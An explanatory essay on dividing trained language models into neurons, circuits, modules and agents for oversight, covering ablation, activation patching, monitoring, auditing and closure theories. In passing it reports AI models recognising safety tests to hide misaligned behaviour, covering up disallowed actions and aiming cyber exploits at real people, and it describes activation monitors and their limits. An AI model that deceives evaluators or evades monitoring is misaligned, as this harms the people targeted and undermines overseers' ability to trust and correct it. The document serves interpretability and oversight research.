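# How to divide learned AI systems into circuits, modules and agents for oversight

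## What a decomposition of a learned system is

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Engineers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but a training process sets their values, adjusting them step by step until the program predicts its training text well. Anyone who wants to explain what the trained program does, or to repair it, has to break it into parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this by studying a model's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs.

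A decomposition divides a system into parts and explains how the parts interact to produce its behaviour. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) connect this idea to the philosophy of science, where Bechtel and Abrahamsen define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. "Component" can mean any part that a decomposition names, whatever its size.

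### The parts of a transformer

Most current AI assistants are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's openly released models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The transformer turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector.

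Each layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector; each adds its output to it. If h is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ goes on to the next layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

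An attention block consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head calculates how much weight to give the current position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the heads' outputs add up, so an analyst can study each head as a separate part. They also found heads with recognisable jobs. Given the sequence A B C A B, one head in a small two-layer model records at C that B came just before it. A head in the next layer uses that record to find C and predict it as the next token.

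MLP blocks contain the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and puts it through a nonlinear function to get one number, its activation. (In many recent models, the activation is the product of two such sums, only one of which goes through the function.) The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats each neuron as a small push in a set direction that switches on in certain contexts. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, has 442,368 neurons (36 layers of 12,288), according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of experiments on neurons.

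A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activations, the intermediate results of a single run, change with every prompt.

### Why the parts have no labels

An engineer can therefore list every layer, head and neuron in a transformer and give each one an address, such as layer 23, neuron 8079. The address doesn't show what the part does, because training changes each weight in whatever way improves the predictions and nobody assigns a task to any unit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* said in 2023 that researchers know the arithmetic of each neuron exactly but cannot tell why it produces the model's behaviour, which makes failures hard to diagnose and fix, and safety hard to certify.

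Observing a model's behaviour from outside does not show how it computes its answers either. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that two models can give identical answers by very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

The individual numbers in the residual stream have no meaning of their own, because, as Elhage and colleagues observe, one could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that connects to it without changing the model's behaviour. The same rotation applied to neurons would generally change the model's behaviour, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This gives an analyst some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

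Researchers dispute how far that expectation holds. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller Meta model, that pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron becomes active does not mention John. But they also found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and argues that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks. Even if that is right, researchers still have to find out what each neuron or circuit does.

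### Candidate parts, from small to large

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct arrives at "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This single question can illustrate several kinds of component.

A neuron is one hidden unit in an MLP block. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 becomes active around the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues took 50 questions of the Dallas type and multiplied this neuron's activation by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, this change alone could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

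A feature is a direction or other pattern in a network's activations that analysts take to represent one concept. In their survey, Barez and colleagues give refusal as an example. Researchers found a direction in the residual stream that they can add to make a model more likely to decline a request, or remove to make it less likely. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. A feature can spread over many neurons, and according to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap.

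A parameter component is one of a set of vectors in weight space that add up to the network's weights. For example, a layer with inputs x and y and outputs 2x + y and x + 2y has the weights 2, 1, 1 and 2. It can be written as the sum of two simpler layers. One adds 1.5(x + y) to both outputs, and the other adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts it from the second. One part therefore handles the sum of the inputs and the other handles their difference, although no single weight does either. Unlike a pattern of activations, these parts exist even when the network isn't running.

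A circuit is a subset of components and connections said to produce one behaviour. For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues' automatic method kept 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They then hand-picked 23 of these whose descriptions were especially meaningful, and drew a circuit that leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

The word "module" can mean either a group of components that interact strongly with each other and weakly with the rest, or a group that serves one function. The 23 neurons fall into six groups of the functional kind, four for the ideas of a capital, a state, Dallas and Texas, and two for the outputs "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. Intervening on the "state" group did not change the top answer. The six groups match those that an earlier study found in a different model with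 a different kind of component. The match is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence because the 23 neurons were chosen by hand with the earlier result already known.

Finally, an agent is a system, or part of one, whose behaviour is well explained by goals that it adapts its actions to reach. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a simple example. If an opponent blocks one line of attack, the program plays another. An observer who assumes that it plays to win can predict a good deal about its play without examining its neurons.

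### Explaining one behaviour and summarising the whole

These components can serve two kinds of explanation, which Erik Jenner's *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022) calls subset and quotient explanations. A subset explanation isolates the part of a network behind one behaviour and explains it in full. A quotient explanation describes the whole network as a few interacting blocks without explaining the inside of each block. The name comes from mathematics, where a quotient of a set groups together elements that count as equivalent. Jenner compares the two to a chapter of a book and a summary of the book. The chapter gives every word of one part, while the summary covers the whole plot but gives hardly any of the wording.

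Subset and quotient explanations show the same contrast in what they predict. A subset explanation tends to give the network's exact output, but only on a restricted set of inputs, while a quotient explanation tends to cover many inputs but give only some property of the output. This property is the result of applying a second function, which discards detail, to the network's output.

Jenner's typical example of a subset explanation is research that traced how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". A typical quotient explanation comes from work that searches a whole network for clusters of closely connected neurons. Research on a small network trained to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, falls between the two. The researchers explained nearly everything the network did, so the two kinds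 of explanation nearly coincide in this case.

A short program shows why success at one task does not bring success at the other. The program takes two whole numbers and a switch, and returns their sum when the switch is off and their product when it is on. Suppose Ana studies only runs with the switch off and works out the adder completely. She can predict every output of this kind, such as 7 for 3 and 4, but she does not know what happens when the switch is on, or that the program contains a multiplier. Ben has instead established that the program has two blocks and a selector that passes on the result of one of them. He knows that damage to one block will leave the other block's answers intact, and he has noticed that turning the switch on raises the result whenever both numbers exceed 2. But he cannot say what 3 and 4 give in either position of the switch. If the program's dangerous behaviour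 is in the multiplier, Ana's complete account of the adder will not reveal it, and Ben will know only where to look for it.

Jenner presents the distinction as an intuition, not a theorem. A reader points out in a comment under the essay that a high-level model of a network also holds only within some range of inputs, so it too covers a subset. For real networks, the difference is probably one of degree.

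### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers in both projects check whether a component matters by interfering with it. In ablation, they see what changes when they remove the component or replace its activity with a neutral value, such as zero (zero ablation) or its average over a set of prompts (mean ablation). In activation patching, they run the network on two prompts and copy the component's activity from one run into the other.

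The second method, copying activations from another prompt, is more selective than ablation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations also encode that the text is in English and that it states a fact about a place. Ablation can remove all of this information at once. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version of the prompt changes only the language.

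In a successful patch, Lincroft and colleagues took a model's layer-20 internal state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and inserted it at the same layer into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", which shows that this one state was sufficient to carry the difference between the two landmarks.

The results of such experiments depend on how the components fit together, as a three-component network adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Components A and B feed into C, which is the output. A and B both equal 1 on the original prompt and 0 on an altered prompt, so each averages 0.5 across the two. In one version of the network, C is the product of A and B, so it equals 1 only if both do. In the other version, C is the larger of the two, so it equals 1 if either does.

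| Experiment | C = A × B | C = larger of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no change | 1 | 1 |
| Original prompt, A set to zero | 0 | 1 |
| Original prompt, A set to its average | 0.5 | 1 |
| Original prompt, A copied from the altered run | 0 | 1 |
| Altered prompt, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Altered prompt, A copied from the original run | 0 | 1 |
| Altered prompt, C copied from the original run | 1 | 1 |

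The effect of an intervention is the output before it minus the output after it. In the product network, setting A to zero has an effect of 1 − 0 = 1, and setting it to its average has an effect of 0.5. A is necessary there but not sufficient, because restoring A alone on the altered prompt leaves B at 0 and the output at 0. In the other network, A is sufficient but not necessary. Restoring A alone restores the answer, but removing A has no effect because B still supplies a 1. Someone who only ablated components one at a time in that network would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although removing both reduces the output to 0. Copying C restores the answer in both networks but gives no information about A or B, because C already contains whatever they contributed.

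Zero ablation and patching from the altered run give the same numbers here only because A happens to equal 0 on the altered prompt. In a real network, the component may rarely take the value zero, and the damage may then result from setting it to an unusual value. Heimersheim and Nanda consider replacing the component's value with its average somewhat better grounded than setting it to zero, but they generally prefer patching between prompts to both.

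The kind of redundancy shown in the right-hand column occurs in practice. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads take over when researchers disable the heads that normally copy the name "Mary" to the output. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured effect was less than a third of the true contribution. Researchers need more elaborate tests than these to check a proposed set of parts for faithfulness, which means whether it reproduces the full network's behaviour.

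### What oversight covers

The overseer of an AI system is the person, team or other automated system that monitors, audits, corrects or certifies it. Monitoring happens while the system runs, for instance with a detector that raises an alarm when a component linked to weapons becomes active. Auditors search for objectionable behaviour, including behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger. Incident investigators start from an output that has already occurred, such as a command that deleted a customer's files, and work back to its cause. Editing changes the system itself, perhaps to remove hazardous knowledge without harming its other abilities. Certifying a system means vouching to others that it meets a standard.

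These jobs differ in how much of the network they involve. One well-supported circuit may be enough to explain the deleted files. A certificate usually has to cover prompts that nobody has tried, and the basic experiments give limited help with those. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

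## Stating what the overseer needs to know

An overseer has to decide what question a decomposition should answer before choosing whether to divide the system into neurons, circuits or other parts. One circuit may be enough to explain why a model deleted files. But a company that tells a regulator its model cannot help anyone build a weapon has to examine nearly the whole network, because the ability could be anywhere in it.

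### Five uses and their demands

Four requirements vary from one use to another. Coverage is the share of the network that the decomposition must account for. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs means the decomposition's predictions hold for prompts unlike those the analysts studied. Agreement means a second team analysing the same model would identify the same parts. Cost includes the analysts' time as well as computing. The entries below are rough judgements of what each use requires, not measured thresholds.

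| Use | Coverage | Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs | Agreement between analysts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Low: one dependable signal per danger | High: users write prompts nobody foresaw | Low: the alarm's track record matters more | Must be tiny per run |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | Broad but shallow | Moderate: auditors can check each lead | Low for leads, high for findings | Moderate: audits have deadlines |
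| Finding the cause of an incident | Narrow but deep | Low for the cause, high for the repair | High if outsiders must accept the result | Can be high per case |
| Removing or editing a capability | Every route to the capability, and whatever shares its parts | High | Moderate: tests of the edited model can settle disputes | High, but mostly paid once |
| Filing evidence with a regulator | Everything the claim covers | High | High | High, and the regulator pays to check |

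Monitoring has become more urgent because written reasoning is now a less dependable guide to what models do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads activations could catch what is missing from the text. It can work without a full explanation of the network, but its false-alarm rate must be very low. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million are dangerous, and that a detector catches 99 of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If the false-alarm rate doubles when users start writing a new kind of prompt, the reviewers' workload nearly doubles.

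An auditor doesn't know in advance what to look for, so needs to search widely. Wrong leads are tolerable as long as somebody checks them. For example, when auditing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, then corroborated its findings by independent methods (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

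Incident investigators have an easier job in one respect, since the prompt and the output already exist. They can spend days on a single run, and their account of the cause has to hold only for that run, though a repair based on it has to hold more widely. But they may also need to convince other people that the account is right. Lindsey describes cases in which AI systems, Claude among them, directed cyber exploits at real people and systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic wants to explain such cases to the public, which takes more than a plausible story.

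*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent signs of social emotion from a standard analysis. The analysis had made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance. Several interpretability methods have a similar weakness and can produce convincing explanations of networks whose weights are still random, even though these networks have no learned mechanism to explain. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit rival hypotheses and stating how uncertain it is. It also cites a study in which different groups of neuroscientists got different results from the same data and question. An investigator whose conclusion might be used in court would want to know whether a second team would trace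 the fault to the same components.

An overseer has to identify more of a model's components to edit an ability than to monitor it. In GPT-2 small, an overseer can detect name-copying by watching the main attention heads, but removing it also requires finding the backup heads, which contribute little until the main heads fail.

The editor also has to decide which mechanisms to remove. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, imagine three circuits that each conceal information the model has. One detects a regulator's tests and hides the model's ability to write malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. An analyst could reasonably label all three "deceptive". That label might be enough for an auditor looking for any concealment,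 but an editor who removed every circuit with that label would remove two safeguards along with the threat.

Evidence in a regulatory filing must meet the hardest demands together. Finding one circuit for a dangerous ability shows that the ability exists, but a failed search is weak evidence of its absence unless the search covered every place the circuit could be. The company filing the evidence also chose the method and benefits from a favourable result. If different methods divide the system into different parts, the company can submit the most reassuring result without stating anything false. Agreement between analysts therefore matters more here than in monitoring, where missed incidents and useless alarms eventually reveal a bad detector.

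### Whether one decomposition is correct

All of this would be simpler if every network had a single correct division. An overseer could find it once and use it for all five jobs, and if two analysts disagreed, at least one would be wrong. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) express this hope in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* when they write of "carving neural networks at their joints". The image comes from Plato, who compared good classification to a butcher cutting at the joints.

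Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. They point to feature splitting, a common result with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as a sum of a few features. Depending on the experimenter's settings, the same activations yield a short list of broad features or a long list of narrow ones, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the lists. Williams and colleagues argue that there may be no single true list to find, while many others take feature splitting as a sign that the method has not yet found the true features.

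Their alternative is explanatory pluralism, the view that a science often needs several models of the same thing, suited to different aims. Biologists may treat the firing of a neuron as a single step in one explanation, and in another explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels. Neither level is more real, and which one matters depends on the biologist's aim. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

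The biological example supports pluralism less than it seems to, because someone who believes a system has one correct decomposition can accept it. If small mechanisms always nest neatly inside larger ones, the complete hierarchy could be that decomposition, and an overseer would choose the level that suits their purpose. The backup heads in GPT-2 small do not settle the question either, because the monitor and the editor choose different heads from the same list. Supporting pluralism requires a case in which two purposes call for parts that overlap without either containing the other.

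Suppose a bank sets loans with the earlier layer, which has inputs x and y and outputs 2x + y and x + 2y. Here x is an applicant's income and y is the average income in the neighbourhood. The first output sets the size of the loan and the second sets its length. The law forbids the bank to base the size of a loan on the neighbourhood, so the overseer who enforces this rule needs the single weight that connects y to the first output. A second overseer wants an alarm for applicants whose income is far from their neighbours', because the bank has little experience with them. This overseer needs the component that adds 0.5(x − y) to the first output and subtracts the same amount from the second, because that component is zero whenever the two incomes match.

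| Version of the layer, with x = 4 and y = 1 | Loan size | Loan length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 6 |
| Without the weight from y to loan size | 8 | 6 |
| Without the difference component | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The difference component and the single weight can't replace each other. Removing the difference component leaves a loan size of 1.5(x + y), which still depends on the neighbourhood. The single weight contributes 1 whatever the applicant earns, so it doesn't reveal a gap. The parts don't nest either, since the weight of 1 combines 1.5 from the component that handles the sum with −0.5 from the one that handles the difference. Yet both divisions add up exactly to the layer's weights.

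Someone who thinks networks have natural joints could argue that if later layers responded only to the difference between these outputs, the division into sum and difference would explain the bank's model better than a list of single weights. That seems right, but the first overseer would still have to change the one weight, so Williams and colleagues have the stronger argument in this case. Their view does not make every division acceptable, because both overseers agree about what each intervention does, and an experiment could prove either of them wrong.

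Real networks may allow fewer useful divisions than this layer does. Cammarata trained versions of one image network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular cars. How finely these networks are divided into parts depends on their capacity, whereas with a sparse autoencoder it depends partly on the analyst's settings. If the pattern holds generally, an overseer could start from a network's own neurons, which no analyst chose, but would still have to decide which ones to group together. Cammarata also concedes that the share of neurons with a single job varies with what one counts as "one thing".

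A regulator therefore has to set the purpose and tests for a decomposition before anyone submits one. Otherwise two honest teams can submit different but accurate lists of parts, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the model or only wanted to know different things.

### Whether to keep aiming for full understanding

The largest laboratories have moved towards narrower questions. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on completely reverse-engineering networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now looks for problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress with proxy tasks, concrete tasks where success would be evidence of progress towards the larger goal.

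Its experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving how closely the autoencoders reproduced a model's activations with a limited number of active features. Perfect reproduction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and the researchers couldn't say what a somewhat better score meant for practical use. They learned more from trying the autoencoders on actual tasks, where the results were mostly disappointing except when the task was to discover things nobody had thought to look for.

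Another reason was that partial understanding had already proved useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. They did this without fully decomposing the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* therefore recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, or training a small classifier on its activations, and designing something more complex only when those fail.

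Nanda and colleagues allow that ambitious work might succeed with more time and investment, and they do not call it useless or say it should stop. Nanda himself is pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest, incremental work. The appeal to Newton is not very strong, because it ignores the open-ended programmes that led nowhere. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply to the DeepMind post, argues that interpretability methods need extra resources, and that if they must beat less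 demanding methods that never look inside the model, only work that wins that comparison will survive, whether or not it explains anything. This is a real danger for a research field, but the comparison is the right one for an overseer who needs a working monitor by next month.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a broader case against mechanistic work in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour does not reduce to tidy interactions between small parts, and that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would probably leave out something important. They would start with patterns spread across many neurons and go into finer detail only where necessary. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism because a mechanism can have large parts as well as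 small ones. This answers the objection about small parts, but a faithful account of a whole model might still be too long for anyone to use, whatever the size of its parts.

Leo Gao, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal of understanding a model's mechanisms in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), mainly because observing behaviour is often not enough to tell which hypothesis is right, for example when a model may be scheming against its developers. Understanding the mechanism would help as a debugger helps a programmer who has relied on print statements. Gao also thinks the field is advancing, because researchers keep finding simpler circuits that remain faithful to the model. The argument is strongest for audits and regulatory filings, where a well-behaved model and a deceptive one could pass the same tests.

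Anthropic's team also changed course. It had long aimed to understand networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models at several levels of abstraction. DeepMind's team had stressed how far off complete reverse-engineering still seemed, whereas Lindsey stresses that developers increasingly need to catch misbehaviour that models do not put into words, trace the causes of incidents, and anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

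Many researchers still work on reverse-engineering despite these announcements. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, a survey of research groups, estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, while Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page gave 100 to 200 for the older programme. Both lists include Lee Sharkey, so the camps overlap. Commercial interest also continues. In November 2026, The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

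## Whether the right level of description can be known in advance

The purpose of a decomposition narrows the choice of level but does not settle it. An overseer who wants an alarm for one dangerous behaviour could look for its cause in single neurons, in a circuit or in a large module. If someone could name the right level before studying the network, a regulator could write it into a rule, and a laboratory could build its tools before training the next model. Researchers use "level" in two senses, and whether anyone can name the right one in advance depends partly on which sense they mean.

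### Two meanings of "level"

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, separated three questions about any system that processes information: what problem it solves, what procedure and representations it uses, and what physical parts carry out the procedure. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels of analysis with a cash register. The register's goal is addition. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or work in binary, and its implementation might be gears or silicon.

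Deception in an AI system raises different questions at each of Marr's levels. At the level of the goal, researchers have to define lying for such a system and find out which inputs cause it. At the level of the algorithm, they ask how the model represents what is true and how it combines this with a representation of the intention to deceive. At the level of implementation, they ask which layers and heads carry out the algorithm. He and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have mostly studied implementation and neglected the goal. The answers also constrain one another, since a known goal rules out algorithms that would not achieve it.

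Levels of organisation are formed by parts within parts. A biological neuron contains ion channels, for example, and in a transformer an attention head may belong to a circuit, and the circuit to a module. Williams and colleagues draw on the philosopher Carl Craver for this account of nested mechanisms. William Wimsatt, another philosopher of science, described levels of organisation as the scales at which regularity and predictability peak.

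Marr's questions apply at each of these sizes. The goal of a name-copying head is to raise the score of one name, while the goal of the whole circuit is to complete the sentence with the right person. Each has its own algorithm and implementation. An overseer who reports examining a model "at the algorithmic level" therefore has not said which components they examined.

The overseer's purpose often determines in advance which of Marr's levels to use. For example, somebody who needs to delete an ability has to know how it is implemented. The level of organisation is harder to choose in advance because it depends on what training produces.

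### When a level has rules of its own

Herbert Simon's 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity* gave an early account of why some groupings work. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room soon reach the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. Someone forecasting temperatures over the next few hours can therefore record one per room instead of one per cubicle.

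A more exact condition comes from the study of Markov chains, processes in which the probability of each next state is fixed and depends only on the present state. Suppose a chain has states A, B and C, and an analyst wants to merge A and B into a single state. If A and B each move to C with probability 0.2, the merger loses no information needed to predict moves to C. If the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, the analyst still needs to know whether the chain is in A or B. A chain is called strongly lumpable for a given grouping if, within each group, every state has the same total probability of moving to any given other group.

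The effect of a bad merger depends on the rest of the chain. In the first two chains below, C always leads to A, and any step from A or B that does not lead to C goes to the other of the two. In the third chain, every step that does not lead to C lands on A or B with equal probability. The entries give the chance that the next step leads to C.

| Chain | On entering M from C | After one more step in M | After two more steps in M | After someone sets the state to B |
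|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A 0.1, B 0.4, switching | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A 0.1, B 0.4, shuffled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

In the second chain, M has no fixed chance of leading to C, so its description must also record how long the chain has been in M. In the third chain, an observer who only watches will see M lead to C exactly a quarter of the time and have no reason to split M. But that figure is wrong as soon as somebody intervenes and puts the chain in B. Mathematicians call such a chain weakly lumpable, because merging its states works only from certain starting conditions. A description of a network that fits ordinary runs could fail in the same way when an overseer edits a component, or when an unusual prompt changes how often the model enters each internal state.

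A network can be nearly decomposable without being lumpable. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) consider a walker who moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities. All the links within communities have one strength, and all the links between them have another, much weaker one. The walker's present community is enough to predict the next one, and knowing the exact node would not improve the prediction. The weak links make the walker stay longer in each community, but it is the uniformity of the links that allows each community's nodes to be merged without making this prediction worse. Adding one link from a single node to another community would make the merger inexact, although the network would still be nearly decomposable.

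### Computational closure

Rosas and colleagues generalise lumpability to processes with memory. They start with the example of a computer running the command c = a + b, where the value of c depends on a and b and not on the state of individual electrons. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, makes the same point about control, noting that changing a program's code reliably changes what the hardware does, whatever the electrons are doing.

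Let X be the detailed process and Z a coarser description of it. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the details do not improve predictions of Z once its own history is available. Causal closure means that every difference in X that matters to the future of Z also appears as a difference in Z. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two conditions are equivalent, though the causal reading holds only if X leaves out no hidden influences.

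An analyst tests for computational closure by comparing two machines. The analyst builds the first by merging all the histories of X that give the same forecast of X's future, which yields the simplest machine that predicts X as well as possible. The analyst builds the second from Z in the same way. Z is computationally closed if merging states of the first machine produces the second. When Z depends only on the present state of X, informational closure guarantees computational closure, but the reverse does not hold.

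A model of a gas in two connected chambers satisfies all three conditions. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. Suppose that 10 of 40 molecules are on the left and q is 0.5. Whichever 10 molecules these are, the number on the left then falls by one with probability 0.125, rises by one with probability 0.375 and otherwise stays the same.

However, a system can have more than one closed level. In the community example, the walker's community is a closed level, and so is the size of that community if several communities have equal sizes. Pure noise that runs alongside a process also passes the test for informational closure, although it computes nothing. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, studies a network that stores letters in every rotation and reflection. One closed level ignores rotation but records whether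 a letter is mirrored, while another ignores left-right flips but distinguishes quarter-turns. Neither contains the other, so closed levels can cut across each other, as the two divisions of the bank's loan model did.

Applying this theory to a large trained network is difficult. The 2024 version assumes a discrete set of states and statistics that stay the same over time. A transformer's activations vary continuously, and because each layer has its own weights, the statistics change from step to step if layers are treated as successive moments. Rosas and colleagues' only neural network example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory whose weights come from a formula. They concede that estimating the predictive machines for large systems is hard.

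Two other works come nearer to trained networks. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) cites studies that found the states of such predictive machines in networks' activations. These findings show that a network can track the process behind its data, but not that a particular grouping of its components is closed. Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Invariance before structure*, trained a ten-number summary of a fixed random network of 500 units. They measured how much better the summary predicted its own future than the separate units did. The score fell and then rose, but it stayed below zero throughout, partly because the measure counts information more than once when many units share it. They therefore interpret only the trend, and a rising score is not a test of closure.

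### Natural latents

The theory of natural latents concerns concepts rather than components. A latent is an unobserved variable that a model uses to explain observations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer's latent is guaranteed to be expressible in terms of another's, whatever model the other has built. With such a guarantee, an overseer would know some of the concepts to look for in a network before examining its internals.

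They impose two conditions on a latent that links two observations. Mediation requires that, once the latent is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other. Redundancy requires that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated regions. An observer can work out the temperature from the molecules in either region and, once they know it, can learn nothing more about one region by studying the other.

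If Alice's latent meets both conditions, it is a function of any latent with which Bob fully explains the link between the observations. This is because a latent that accounts for everything the observations share must determine anything that can be worked out from the first alone and also from the second alone. Alice can be sure that Bob's latent translates into hers only if each observation alone determines hers, because Bob could use either observation as his latent.

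Two unreliable smoke detectors show how this can fail. Suppose each sounds half the time and they agree 90% of the time. Alice could explain the agreement by using the first detector's reading as the latent, and Bob by using the second's. Both explanations satisfy mediation, but knowing Bob's latent leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Alice's, down from 1 bit. No exact natural latent exists in this case. The theorems do tolerate smaller errors. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000. The two batches usually have the same majority side, so seeing one batch leaves, on average, only about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority.

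The guarantee assumes that both observers make the same predictions about the observations and agree on how to divide the world into them. The first assumption fails for any text that a language model predicts better than its overseers do. Wentworth and Lorell prove theorems but report no experiment on a trained network, though they cite evidence that different networks learn similar representations. Even if the guarantee applied to a network, it would not settle which level of organisation to describe. It might show that a model of gases should represent temperature, but that representation could be in one neuron or spread across a thousand.

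### Grounds for choosing in advance

An overseer can list candidate components, such as attention heads and neurons, from the architecture alone, but cannot tell from it which ones matter for a given behaviour. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied four simple tasks in Pythia, a family of openly released language models. Within the same architecture, completing a sentence with the right name relied on several kinds of attention head, while making a verb agree with its subject mostly involved MLP blocks and little attention-head activity.

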